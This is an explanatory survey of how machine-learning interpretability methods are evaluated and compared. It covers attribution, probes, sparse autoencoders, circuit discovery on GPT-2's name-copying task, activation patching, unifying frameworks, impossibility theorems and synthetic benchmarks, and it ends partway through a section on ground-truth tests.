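# How interpretability methods are compared: benchmarks, unification studies and publication incentives

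## What interpretability methods do and why they are hard to compare

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that tries to explain why a trained model produces its outputs. People design a neural network's training procedure, but the training itself sets the network's internal numbers, often billions of them, and leaves no record of what they mean. An interpretability method is a procedure that takes such a model and returns a claim about how or why it works, such as which words affected an output or which part of the network produced it. Many such methods exist, and their claims about the same model often conflict. In a smaller literature of benchmarks, comparisons and refutations, researchers try to determine which claims to believe.

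One small task appears often in that literature. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, finishes the line "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. The numbers at any intermediate step are its activations. At the end, the model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. Across 100,000 sentences of this pattern, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The task is still in use, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model. The two figures can both be right, since the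 higher one only compares the scores of the two names, but they show how much results depend on the choice of measure, even before anyone tries to explain the model's behavior.

### The main families

A feature attribution method takes one input and the model's output, and scores each part of the input. For the store sentence, it would score each word, presumably high for "Mary" and the second "John", and low for "store". Attribution takes little compute and works on large models, but it leaves out everything that happens between the input and the output. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) also warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that different attribution methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction.

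To build a probe, a researcher collects a model's activations from many sentences, labels each with some property, such as whether the name at this position has appeared before, and trains a small classifier to predict the label. The result is the classifier and its accuracy. High accuracy shows that the label can be predicted from the activations, but later layers may never use that information, or the classifier may have learned something that only correlates with the property.

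A probe can only find what the researcher thought to label, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels at the start. It rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, so the output is a short list of dictionary entries, each with a strength. At the second "John", one might hope to see an entry that is active whenever a name repeats. The entries have no names, so someone has to read the texts that activate each one and write a description. Because a dictionary can hold millions of entries, *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* presents a pipeline in which other language models write and score the descriptions.

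Circuit discovery starts from a model and a task, usually given as a set of prompts, and returns a circuit, the subset of components and connections that supposedly carries out the task. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found for the store sentence consists of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, the units that move information between positions in the text. In outline, some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice, others then suppress attention to that name, and a final group, the name mover heads, copies the remaining name to the output.

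In steering, the researcher adds a direction in activation space to the model's activations while it runs and observes how its behaviour changes. A common way to find a direction is to average the activations on each of two contrasting sets of prompts and take the difference. If adding a direction thought to represent "Mary has already appeared twice" made the model answer "John", that would be some evidence that the direction does represent that property.

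The newest family returns plain English. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a pair of models, both adapted from copies of the model under study. One turns an activation into a short text; the other turns the text back into an activation. Training rewards the pair when the round trip ends close to where it began. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) writes the quantity that training minimises as the average of

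1 − cos(AR(z), h),

where h is the original activation, z the text, and AR(z) the activation rebuilt from the text. The cosine is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction. An Activation Oracle, which Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, introduced, takes a question along with the activations and answers it in words. They trained theirs on about a million examples with known answers, such as whether a movie review was positive or which words came just before the activation.

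### Activation patching

Many of the tests that researchers apply to these claims rest on an intervention: change something inside the model and see whether the output changes as the claim predicts. The usual form is activation patching. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, break it into six steps, which for the store sentence would go like this:

1. Choose two prompts that differ in one respect. Here, the original sentence (answer "Mary") and a version in which Mary gives the drink (answer "John").
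2. Choose a component, for instance the output of one attention head at the last word.
3. Run the model on the first prompt and save that component's activations.
4. Run the model on the second prompt, but overwrite the component's activations with the saved ones. The rest of the network computes as usual.
5. Compare the logits for "Mary" and "John" with those from an ordinary run on the second prompt.
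6. Repeat for every component of interest.

If the patched run shifts towards "Mary", the component carries something that distinguishes the two prompts. It need not carry anything else. Both prompts are English sentences and both call for a name, so patching between them cannot locate the parts of the model that handle English or that expect a name. Barez and colleagues write the effect of patching a set of components S during a run on prompt x as

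s(S, x) = M(f(x)) − M(f(x with S overwritten)),

where f is the model and M a score computed from its output, such as the logit of one name minus the logit of the other.

The direction of copying affects what the experiment shows. Copying activations from the prompt that produces the behaviour into one that does not (denoising) shows which activations are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying the other way (noising) shows which are necessary for it. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a component C that depends on A and B. If C needs both, restoring only A does not restore C, but breaking only A stops C from working, so only noising finds A. If either A or B is enough, only denoising finds A.

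GPT-2 small contains something close to the either-is-enough arrangement. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name mover heads at once by replacing their activations with averages, the gap between the two names' logits fell by only 5%, because other heads that don't normally do the copying had taken over. A researcher who ran only that experiment would have concluded that the name movers hardly mattered.

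Patching one site at a time also misses effects that appear only when two sites change together. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) measures this gap for idealised networks in which components connect through affine maps (a linear map plus a constant) and cubic polynomials describe the possible effects. Single-site patching misses 30.0% of the dimensions of the space of possible effects with two sites, and 71.4% with five. Counting polynomial terms gives the same figures. A cubic in two variables has ten terms, and three of them (xy, x²y and xy²) vanish whenever either variable stays at a baseline of zero. With five variables, 40 of the 56 terms mix variables.

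### Why the results are hard to compare

Nobody has a known correct explanation of GPT-2 small to check other explanations against. The account of the name movers is a hypothesis with a good deal of support, as is nearly every explanation of a model that came out of ordinary training. Anthropic acknowledges this problem with its natural language autoencoders. No one knows what an activation really encodes, so no one can check a description of it directly, and the company instead scores how well the activation can be reconstructed from the description. A description can score well and still contain falsehoods. For example, one description wrongly included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" as part of the input. Checking the input easily exposes an error like that, but an invented claim about the model's reasoning is much harder to catch.

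The methods also produce different kinds of output, such as a score per word, a classifier's accuracy or a diagram of 26 heads, and each family has its own measure of success. Barez and colleagues point out that researchers judge SAEs by reconstruction error and sparsity, circuits by how much of the behaviour they recover, and steering vectors by how far behaviour moves, although all three can be used to steer a model. They add that papers often report hand-picked examples and leave out simple baselines. An alternative is to grade whole families against general scientific standards. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) does this for SAEs, probes, attention patterns and concept bottleneck models (which force a model to compute through concepts that people chose beforehand), and finds that none of the four is falsifiable, reproducible and predictive at once. But three of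 the four have a "maybe" among their grades, which limits how much the grades help someone choose between methods.

A wrong explanation can also look right. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on models' internal mechanisms, collects cases of such "interpretability illusions". In one, people tried to interpret a direction inside BERT, an older language model, by reading the texts that activated it most strongly. Their answers differed dramatically depending on which collection of texts the examples came from. Researchers have also found plausible meanings for directions picked arbitrarily.

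Numerical scores can also mislead. The 26-head circuit reproduces 87% of the full model's performance on the store task, falling short by 0.46 logits. Wang and colleagues also tried a naive circuit that left out the backup heads and some others, and it scored better, falling short by only 0.1 logits. But the naive circuit did worse when they knocked out the same heads in the circuit and in the full model and compared the two, because the full model had backup heads that the naive circuit lacked. Even the 26-head circuit failed the hardest version of this test, in which an algorithm searched for the most damaging set of heads to remove.

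### Faithful, intelligible, useful

Interpretability methods are hard to compare partly because a "good" explanation can mean different things. An explanation is faithful if it matches the computation the model performs, intelligible if a person can follow it, and useful if someone does a task better with it than without it. A complete listing of a network's weights and activations would be faithful, but a person couldn't follow it.

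In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) use a hypothetical example to show that an explanation can be useful without being faithful to the model. A system highlights the words that supposedly led to a model's answer, but it picks random content words when the answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users trust the highlights that look sensible, so they perform better by accepting more right answers and fewer wrong ones, even though none of the highlights show how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should play no part in measuring faithfulness, because a person who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would not need the explanation. They are particularly worried about a judge who is shown a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but unfaithful reason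 for it. They also expect that no method will be faithful in every case, and they propose measuring degrees of faithfulness on particular models, tasks and inputs instead of classing a method as faithful or not.

Others put usefulness first. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) proposes judging explanations also by what they enable people to do, and argues that the field lacks evaluation criteria, not methods. The invented highlighter would pass such a test. That may not bother someone who wants better decisions on familiar cases, but anyone relying on the highlighter to learn how the model will behave in a new situation would be misled.

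### Standards of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) made the best-known early attempt to organize the evaluation of interpretability. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, they complained that evaluation rested largely on "you'll know it when you see it". At the time, an interpretable model often meant a short decision tree or a linear model with few terms, but their three levels of evaluation are still used beyond that setting.

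- Application-grounded evaluation uses real people on the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses with the system's explanations. The baseline they recommend is how much explanations written by other humans help.
- Human-grounded evaluation keeps the people and simplifies the task. Lay participants might choose the better of two explanations, or use an explanation to predict what the model will output.
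- Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no people, only a formal stand-in for quality such as sparsity. It is cheap, and it is sound only if earlier experiments with people have shown that the stand-in tracks what matters.

Doshi-Velez and Kim also imagined a large table with real tasks as rows, methods as columns and performance in each cell. Researchers could use it to work out which methods suit which tasks. They conceded that filling it would take a lot of work, because every cell needs an experiment in a real application.

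Their levels sort experiments by how close they come to real use. Sharkey and colleagues instead start from the claim being tested, and treat any description of a model's parts as a hypothesis. They complain that researchers have too often presented hypotheses as conclusions, and they list ways to test them. The store sentence illustrates several of these tests. A hypothesis should predict what components do on new inputs. If name movers copy names, they should copy names in general, and Wang and colleagues found that they do so more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. A hypothesis should also predict unusual failures. The circuit relies on detecting the repeated name, so repeating Mary's name as well should make it fail more often. When an added sentence mentioned Mary again, the model preferred "John" 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the added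 sentence mentioned John instead.

Researchers can also test an explanation by using it to build a replacement part by hand and checking whether the network still works, as one group did with the curve detectors of an image model. They can try a method on a network they wrote themselves, so that they already know how it works. Or they can use the explanation for an engineering goal, such as removing a fault from a classifier.

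The most demanding standard is to compete with the best alternatives at reaching such a goal, on real tasks that were not chosen to favour the method. The confusing sentences about Mary would not meet this standard, since Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have found them without the circuit. In 2025 Sharkey and colleagues judged that evaluations on such tasks were still relatively uncommon, and that interpretability tools had not proved consistently useful in them.

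### Four kinds of paper

Research papers contribute to these comparisons in four ways, sometimes in more than one at once. A new-method paper introduces a procedure and shows what it can do. *Activation Oracles* is a fairly careful example. Karvonen and colleagues took their test tasks from earlier work and report that their best oracles matched or beat the strongest earlier technique on three of the four tasks, but they were still evaluating their own method.

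A benchmark or comparison fixes the tasks and the scoring rule, then tests many methods on them. Barez and colleagues list several, including MIB for circuits and for locating variables inside a model, AxBench for steering, and SAEBench for sparse autoencoders. A unification study shows that several methods are cases of one scheme, or describes them in common terms. The field's overlapping vocabulary suggests a need for such studies. Heimersheim and Nanda list interchange intervention, causal tracing, resample ablation and causal mediation analysis among the other names for activation patching.

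A replication or refutation repeats an earlier experiment, or tests its claim under new conditions, and reports whether the claim holds. Such results can be hard to publish because a failed reproduction or a single convincing counterexample may be too little for a full paper. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) call for a shared reviewing platform where researchers could post critiques, negative results and partial replications and revise them at any time.

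## Mathematical studies that unify methods or prove limits

Researchers can compare some interpretability methods without experiments by writing each method as a formula, looking for a shared form, and working out where the results must agree or differ. They can also use the same mathematics to prove that no method of a certain type can do a certain job. Most of this work concerns feature attribution, because attribution methods have short, exact definitions.

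### One product, five methods

Suppose a model multiplies its two inputs, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂, and someone wants to know why it returns 6 for the input (2, 3). Several attribution methods need a baseline, which is an input that represents the absence of any signal. This example uses (0, 0).

- The gradient is the rate at which the output changes as one input changes. For x₁ the rate is x₂, and for x₂ it is x₁, so the scores are (3, 2).
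- Gradient times input multiplies each rate by the input's value, 3 × 2 and 2 × 3, which gives (6, 6).
- Occlusion sets one input to its baseline and records how far the output drops. Removing either input takes the product from 6 to 0, so the scores are again (6, 6).
- Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies by the distance each input has moved. A fraction α of the way along, the gradient is (3α, 2α). Its average is (1.5, 1), and multiplying by (2, 3) gives (3, 3).
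- Shapley values come from game theory. They add the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and average what each one contributes. If x₁ goes first it contributes 0, because x₂ is still 0, and if it goes second it contributes 6. The average is 3, and the same holds for x₂, so the scores are (3, 3).

Only the scores from integrated gradients and Shapley values add up to the output of 6. The gradient's scores add up to 5, and those of occlusion and gradient times input add up to 12. A method satisfies completeness if its scores add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output. The scores that lack this property are still correct, although completeness sounds like a good reason to trust a method. Raising x₁ from 2 to 2.1 raises the output by 0.3, which matches the gradient of 3, and deleting x₁ lowers the output by 6, which matches its occlusion score. Someone who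 read the (3, 3) of integrated gradients as rates of change would wrongly conclude that small changes to the two inputs affect the output equally.

The difficulty comes from the interaction between the inputs. Neither input produces anything without the other, so they produce the 6 jointly, and each method handles that differently. For the sum x₁ + x₂, which has no interaction, the last four methods all return (2, 3), and the gradient returns (1, 1), the weights of the sum.

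### Local function approximation

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showed that eight popular attribution methods all do the same kind of thing. Each one fits a simple model g to the complicated model f in some region around the input x₀:

g\* = the g in G that minimises the average of ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ), with ξ drawn from Z.

Here ξ is a random perturbation of the input, Z is the distribution it is drawn from (the neighbourhood), and ℓ is a loss that measures how badly g matches f. G is the class of simple models allowed. For all eight methods, G contains the linear models, and the fitted weights are the attribution scores. The methods differ only in the neighbourhood and the loss. The last column of the table gives the scores for the product at (2, 3).

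| Method | How it varies the input | What g has to match | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Adds random noise, shrinking to nothing | Gradients | (3, 2) |
| SmoothGrad | Adds random noise | Gradients | (3, 2) |
| C-LIME | Adds random noise | Outputs | (3, 2) |
| Integrated gradients | Scales the whole input by a factor from 0 to 1 | Gradients | (3, 3) |
| Gradient times input | Scales the whole input by a factor close to 1 | Gradients | (6, 6) |
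| LIME | Switches features off, favouring patterns near the input | Outputs | (2, 2) if all patterns count equally |
| KernelSHAP | Switches features off, with Shapley weights | Outputs | (3, 3) |
| Occlusion | Switches off one feature at a time | Drops in output | (6, 6) |

Comparing LIME with KernelSHAP shows how much the weighting matters. With two features there are four on-off patterns, and the product is 6 when both features are on and 0 otherwise. If all four patterns are weighted equally, the best linear fit without a constant term minimises w₁² + w₂² + (6 − w₁ − w₂)², which gives coefficients of (2, 2). KernelSHAP puts infinite weight on the all-off and all-on patterns, so the fit must be exact there, which means the coefficients must add up to 6. The remaining error is smallest when they are equal, at (3, 3), which are the Shapley values.

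Occlusion fits the scheme less closely, because g approximates the drop in output rather than f itself. Some well-known methods, including Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and DeepLIFT, don't fit it at all. DeepLIFT, for example, can give different scores for two networks that compute the same function, so it can't be approximating that function.

Han and colleagues also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any g in G can achieve over all possible inputs. Then for any explanation that fits well in one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood where its worst error is at least d. To prove this, they find the input where the explanation's error is largest and choose a neighbourhood that includes it. The result is modest, since a straight line fitted to one stretch of a curve will fit poorly somewhere else, and if f is itself linear, d is zero and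 the theorem rules out nothing.

In their experiments on a neural network that predicts life expectancy, they altered the features that each method had ranked as least important and measured how much the prediction changed. When they replaced those features with zeros, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient times input did best. When they added random noise instead, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best. Each group did best on the test that used the same kind of perturbation as its methods, so the choice of test largely determines which methods rank highest.

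### The disagreement problem

Because of these differences, people who use attribution tools can get contradictory explanations. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results disagree. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. They didn't mind different score values, since 24 of the 25 thought the values weren't comparable. One had seen two explanations of the same loan decision disagree about whether a past bankruptcy counted towards denial or against it.

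The researchers turned these complaints into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the overlap between two methods' lists of top features:

feature agreement = (number of features in both top-k lists) / k.

Stricter versions also require a shared feature to have the same rank, the same sign, or both. Two more measures compare how the methods rank features that the user chooses.

Krishna and colleagues applied six methods to models trained on criminal-justice records, credit applications, news articles and photographs. On the criminal-justice data, the gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed closely with integrated gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. Under local function approximation, the two pairs differ because the first adds noise to the input and the second scales the input.

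The account fits other kinds of data less well. On news articles, the gradient and gradient times input shared 61% of their top 11 words, although the scheme puts them in different groups. On photographs, the pixel rankings of integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001, and the correlations between other pairs of gradient methods were about as low. The rankings of LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored patches instead of pixels, had a correlation of 0.90. So the formulas explain why methods can disagree, but how much they disagree also depends on the model, the data and what counts as a feature.

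*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes changing the model by training it for agreement between explanation methods as well as accuracy. This gives users fewer contradictions to resolve, but it doesn't show that the explanations are right, since two methods can agree on a wrong answer.

### Other attempts to unify attribution

Local function approximation had predecessors. Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP in 2017 as a framework, based on Shapley values, for methods that switch features on and off. *Explaining by Removing*, by Covert, Lundberg and Lee, then describes more than twenty methods as ways of removing features and summarising the effect on the output. Han and colleagues went further by bringing gradient and removal methods under one definition.

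More recently, Fanale (2026), in *GRALIS*, proved that any attribution method that is additive, linear and continuous has a particular form for each feature i:

φᵢ = ∫ w(q) Δᵢ(q) dμ(q).

Here q is a situation in which one could measure the feature's contribution, such as one where a particular set of other features is present. Δᵢ(q) is the contribution in that situation and w(q) is its weight. The Shapley value of x₁ in the product uses two situations, x₂ absent (contribution 0) and x₂ present (contribution 6), each with a weight of one half. SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients have this form, but standard Grad-CAM doesn't because it sets negative values to zero.

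Fanale then uses the form to build a new method, which shows that a paper unifying existing methods can also add to their number. The new method combines Shapley-style weights with a path like that of integrated gradients. Its scores fall short of completeness because an interaction among d features gets only 1/d of its true value. By that formula, the scores for the product would add up to 3.

The schemes so far all concern input features. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that two other research communities have been using the same techniques under different names. Researchers in data attribution look for the training examples that led to an output, and those in component attribution look for the parts of the model that did. The table gives one of the paper's examples for each combination.

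| Technique | Input features | Training examples | Model components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing or changing one thing | Occlusion | Leave-one-out retraining | Causal tracing |
| Averaging over combinations | SHAP | Data Shapley | Neuron Shapley |
| Gradients | Plain gradients | GradDot | Attribution patching |
| Fitting a linear model | LIME | Datamodels | COAR |

A datamodel is a linear model that predicts another model's output from which training examples were used, much as LIME predicts the output from which input features were kept.

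The parallel is useful mainly because methods that share a technique also share its weaknesses, so a researcher who knows a weakness from one field can expect it in the others. Removing one thing at a time ignores interactions, whether the things are inputs, components or training examples. In the product, this overcounts, because each input gets credit for the full 6. It can also undercount. If f is the larger of two inputs and both equal 1, occlusion gives each a score of 0, because the other input keeps the output at 1. The backup heads in GPT-2 small hid the importance of the name movers in the same way, and removing one of two identical training examples may also change very little.

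Leave-one-out takes far more computation than occlusion, though, because it needs a new training run for each example, whereas occlusion needs only one extra run of the model for each feature. The shared table doesn't reduce that computation, and much of the research on data attribution is about avoiding it.

### A common scheme for reading and editing activations

*Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) fits sparse autoencoders, probes, the logit lens and the tuned lens into one scheme. The logit lens takes an activation from the middle of a language model and applies the matrix that the model normally uses at the very end to score tokens, which gives a list of the tokens the model seems closest to predicting at that point. The tuned lens applies a learned linear correction to the activation first, then does the same.

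In the scheme, an encoder turns an activation x into a list of feature strengths z, and a decoder turns the list back into an activation:

z = σ(x·D) and x̂ = z·D⁻¹.

D is a dictionary of directions, and σ is a simple function, often the identity. The lenses use one direction per token, an SAE learns its dictionary, and a probe's dictionary has a single direction. To test an explanation, the researcher increases one feature in z, decodes the result and lets the model continue from the edited activation. If the feature represents coffee, for example, the model should start to write about coffee.

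SAEs come with a decoder, but the lenses don't, so Bhalla and colleagues built one for them from an approximate inverse of the token matrix. A probe outputs a single number, which isn't enough to rebuild a whole activation, so for probes they added the probe's direction to the activation, as in ordinary steering.

The paper proposes two measures. The intervention success rate is how often the chosen concept appears in the text after the edit. The coherence-intervention tradeoff relates that rate to the quality of the text, which another language model grades for grammar, consistency and relevance to the prompt. The tests covered four models of up to 8 billion parameters, using 210 open-ended prompts and ten simple topics, such as coffee, yoga and San Francisco.

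The lenses generally did best of the methods, with success rates reaching about 0.5 for the logit lens and 0.6 for the tuned lens while coherence stayed within one point of normal. But even their smallest edits noticeably damaged the text. Plain prompting, which just asks the model to talk about the topic, gave a better combination of success and coherence than any of the methods.

The test suited the lenses because it counted a success when a particular word or phrase appeared, and a lens has an entry for every token in the vocabulary. Bhalla and colleagues deliberately chose easy topics to see how well the methods could do under good conditions. On harder concepts (religion, gendered language and writing in French), no method worked consistently across models, and the logit lens couldn't be used for French because no set of tokens stands for it.

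Bhalla and colleagues also found that the probes made mediocre edits, even though every probe classified its training and test sentences with 100% accuracy. They attributed this to spurious correlations in the training sentences. Bad labels were a problem for the SAEs; for example, an entry labelled as coffee actually responded to beans. The edits made with SAEs pointed in almost completely different directions from those made with the lenses, even when both succeeded. The common scheme let the methods be tested on the same task, but it gives no reason to think that they find the same thing inside the model.

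### Causal abstraction

Claims about circuits are hard to compare because each one describes a different mechanism. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, offer a common way to state them. A claim consists of a simple algorithm that people can follow, and an alignment that assigns each variable of the algorithm to a group of activations in the network. Activations that the claim doesn't mention go into a group that it ignores. The claim is exactly true if changing the network and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating the change and making it in the algorithm:

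τ(network after intervention i) = algorithm after intervention ω(i),

where τ translates the network's state into values of the algorithm's variables, and ω translates interventions.

Geiger and colleagues' main example is a task with four shapes. The answer is True if the first pair and the second pair both match, or if neither does. An obvious algorithm computes whether the first pair matches (Y₁) and whether the second pair matches (Y₂), then checks whether Y₁ equals Y₂. Geiger and colleagues wrote a small network by hand to carry out this algorithm, with four neurons representing Y₁ and four others representing Y₂.

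The test uses activation patching to check a prediction. In the input triangle, triangle, triangle, square, the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is False. In a second input, square, triangle, triangle, triangle, the first pair doesn't match. If the four neurons hold Y₁, copying their activations from the second input into a run on the first should make both pairs count as non-matching and switch the network's answer to True, which is what happens.

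With three shapes and four positions there are 81 inputs, and 531,441 ways to combine an original input with two others that supply Y₁ and Y₂. The network and the algorithm agree on all of these combinations. A trained network usually agrees with the algorithm only partially. The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of swaps in which the two give the same output. If every swap takes its values from the original input itself, nothing changes inside the network and the score is ordinary accuracy.

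Geiger and colleagues describe many methods in these terms, including activation patching, circuit analysis, sparse autoencoders, steering, and distributed alignment search, which looks for variables spread across many neurons. They also connect LIME and integrated gradients to the scheme. This helps people compare circuits because researchers have to make vague claims specific. To claim that "these heads copy the remaining name", they must specify a variable, a set of heads, and what they predict every swap will do.

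The framework leaves other decisions to the researcher, who must propose the algorithm and choose how to measure partial agreement. This includes choosing which interventions to try, how to measure the distance between two results, and whether to report an average or a worst case. Geiger and colleagues average over interventions, while an earlier definition by Beckers and colleagues takes the largest error. Two teams could therefore both apply causal abstraction correctly and give the same circuit very different scores.

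### Impossibility theorems

In the product example, completeness didn't help predict the effect of a small change. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this for every method that is complete and linear. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then a feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete and linear.

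Suppose a user wants to decide between two descriptions of how the model behaves when one feature changes slightly, for example "the output rises" and "the output falls". The theorem makes two assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and at least some of the baseline lies outside the range that the user is asking about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to behave in either way inside that range and then continue outside it in straight-line pieces. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this.

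Then any rule for deciding from the attribution scores obeys

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

where specificity is the chance of correctly keeping the first description, sensitivity is the chance of correctly rejecting it, and both refer to the worst case over all the models allowed. Flipping a coin gives 0.5 for each, so in the worst case the scores are no better than a coin.

A model with a single input shows why. Completeness requires the score to equal f(x) − f(baseline), however f behaves in between. Suppose the baseline is 0 and the input is 1. One model is the straight line f(x) = x. Another rises from 0 to 2 as x goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls steadily, passing through 1 at x = 1. Both models get a score of 1, but raising the input slightly increases the first model's output and decreases the second's, so the models can't be told apart by their scores. Bilodeau and colleagues prove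 that for any behaviour near the input and any score, some model in the class has both.

A positive score therefore doesn't mean that raising the feature raises the output, and a score of zero doesn't mean that the feature has no effect. Yet Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival.

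Worst cases may be rare, so they also looked at typical ones. For a simple family of curves with random coefficients, the sign of a complete and linear score is wrong between 25% and 50% of the time. They then trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets, and tested whether attribution methods could tell if raising a feature would raise the output and if the model was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to chance on images.

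The theorem leaves quite a lot possible. If the model is linear, all these methods work. If the question is about a small enough change, the gradient is enough to answer it perfectly. A user can also always run the model again with the feature changed. Suppose the output can't change faster than the input does, and the user wants to know whether a change of up to 0.05 in one feature can move the output by 0.01. By Bilodeau and colleagues' formula, five runs at random values would detect this more than 90% of the time, without false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together, and they estimate it at roughly 20,000 for ten features.

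Other proofs trace the difficulty to correlated features. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) concerns features that carry nearly the same information. If income and rent rise and fall together, one accurate model may rely on income and another, equally accurate, on rent. A ranking that is faithful to each model has to change between them, so it isn't stable. The only way to avoid this is to leave the two features unranked, but then the ranking is incomplete because it no longer orders every pair. The argument takes four lines, and a computer has checked the proof. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that when features are correlated, scoring them individually fails even for very simple functions. It proposes scoring groups of features instead. In the product example, a single score of 6 for the pair would avoid the question of how to divide it.

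*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) examines how much an explanation tells a user beyond the prediction itself. Common explanations add nothing when there are no assumptions about the model, or only weak ones. They become informative if the user already knows that the model is simple or that its output changes smoothly. This is a problem because people mostly want explanations for models they don't know to be simple.

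### Using the theory to choose a method

Unification can save some benchmarking work. C-LIME and SmoothGrad converge to the same scores as the number of samples grows, so a benchmark that includes both is largely testing one method twice. Agreement between them also shouldn't count as independent support for an explanation.

Han and colleagues also recommend choosing a method that returns the model's own weights when the model is linear. For continuous inputs, the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME do this. The other five methods return each weight multiplied by the input's value, so Han and colleagues recommend against using them unmodified on continuous inputs. For yes-or-no features they recommend LIME, KernelSHAP or occlusion, and for features with several distinct values they find none of the eight methods suitable.

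The mathematics shows which question each method answers, but whether this is good advice depends on which question the user has. Someone who wants to know what a change to an input would do needs the weights. But a bank that wants to report how many points an applicant's income added to a credit score needs the weight multiplied by the income, and following the principle would lead it to avoid the methods that provide this.

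In practice, few people seem to choose on these grounds. Krishna and colleagues showed researchers and engineers pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know how to decide. When KernelSHAP was one of the two, they chose it 66.7% of the time. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend starting from the task instead, which often means doing without an attribution method. For example, to find out whether a higher income would get an applicant the loan, the bank can enter a higher income and run the model again.

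## Tests on networks and data with a known answer

The mathematics shows what a method computes, but not whether the method finds the mechanism in a particular network. To test that, researchers build cases where they already know the answer. They can control the data and train a network on it, write the network's weights by hand, or train a network to implement a mechanism they chose in advance. The more the network resembles one trained in the ordinary way, the less certain they can be that their known answer is right.

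### Synthetic data

Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021) released XAI-Bench, a set of artificial tables for testing feature attribution, in *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*. They chose the distribution of the features, such as a multivariate Gaussian (bell curves that can be correlated), and the function that computes the label. They then trained a model on the table and applied attribution methods to the model.

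Many scores for attribution methods depend on the model's average output when some features keep their values and the others vary as they would in the data. Computing Shapley values requires this average for every subset of features, so a single prediction with ten features requires 1,024 averages. In a real table, few or no rows may match the fixed values, so the averages are only estimates. When the data are drawn from a Gaussian, the exact distribution of the other features given the fixed ones is known, so Liu and colleagues can check how well a method's scores correlate with the true Shapley values.

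Even then, there are two kinds of true Shapley value. Suppose a model returns x₁ and ignores x₂, both features have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, their correlation is 0.8, and the input is (1, 1). If only x₂ is known, the correlation gives an estimate of about 0.8 for x₁. Adding x₂ first then contributes 0.8 and adding it second contributes nothing, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.4, and that of x₁ is 0.6. If the calculation instead treats the features as independent, the values are 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. Liu and colleagues call the first kind "true to the data" and the second "true to the model", and they consider the second more suitable for explaining why a model refused someone a loan.

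Researchers still use these tables. *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* (2026) tests a new method on three of them, with random scores as a control. The labels in the three tables come from a weighted sum, a sum of non-linear terms and a step function, respectively.

Knowing which features determine the label doesn't show which ones a trained model uses, because the model may have learned to rely on something that merely correlates with them. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, measure the model's use of each part S of the input directly:

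g = f(x) − f(x with S removed).

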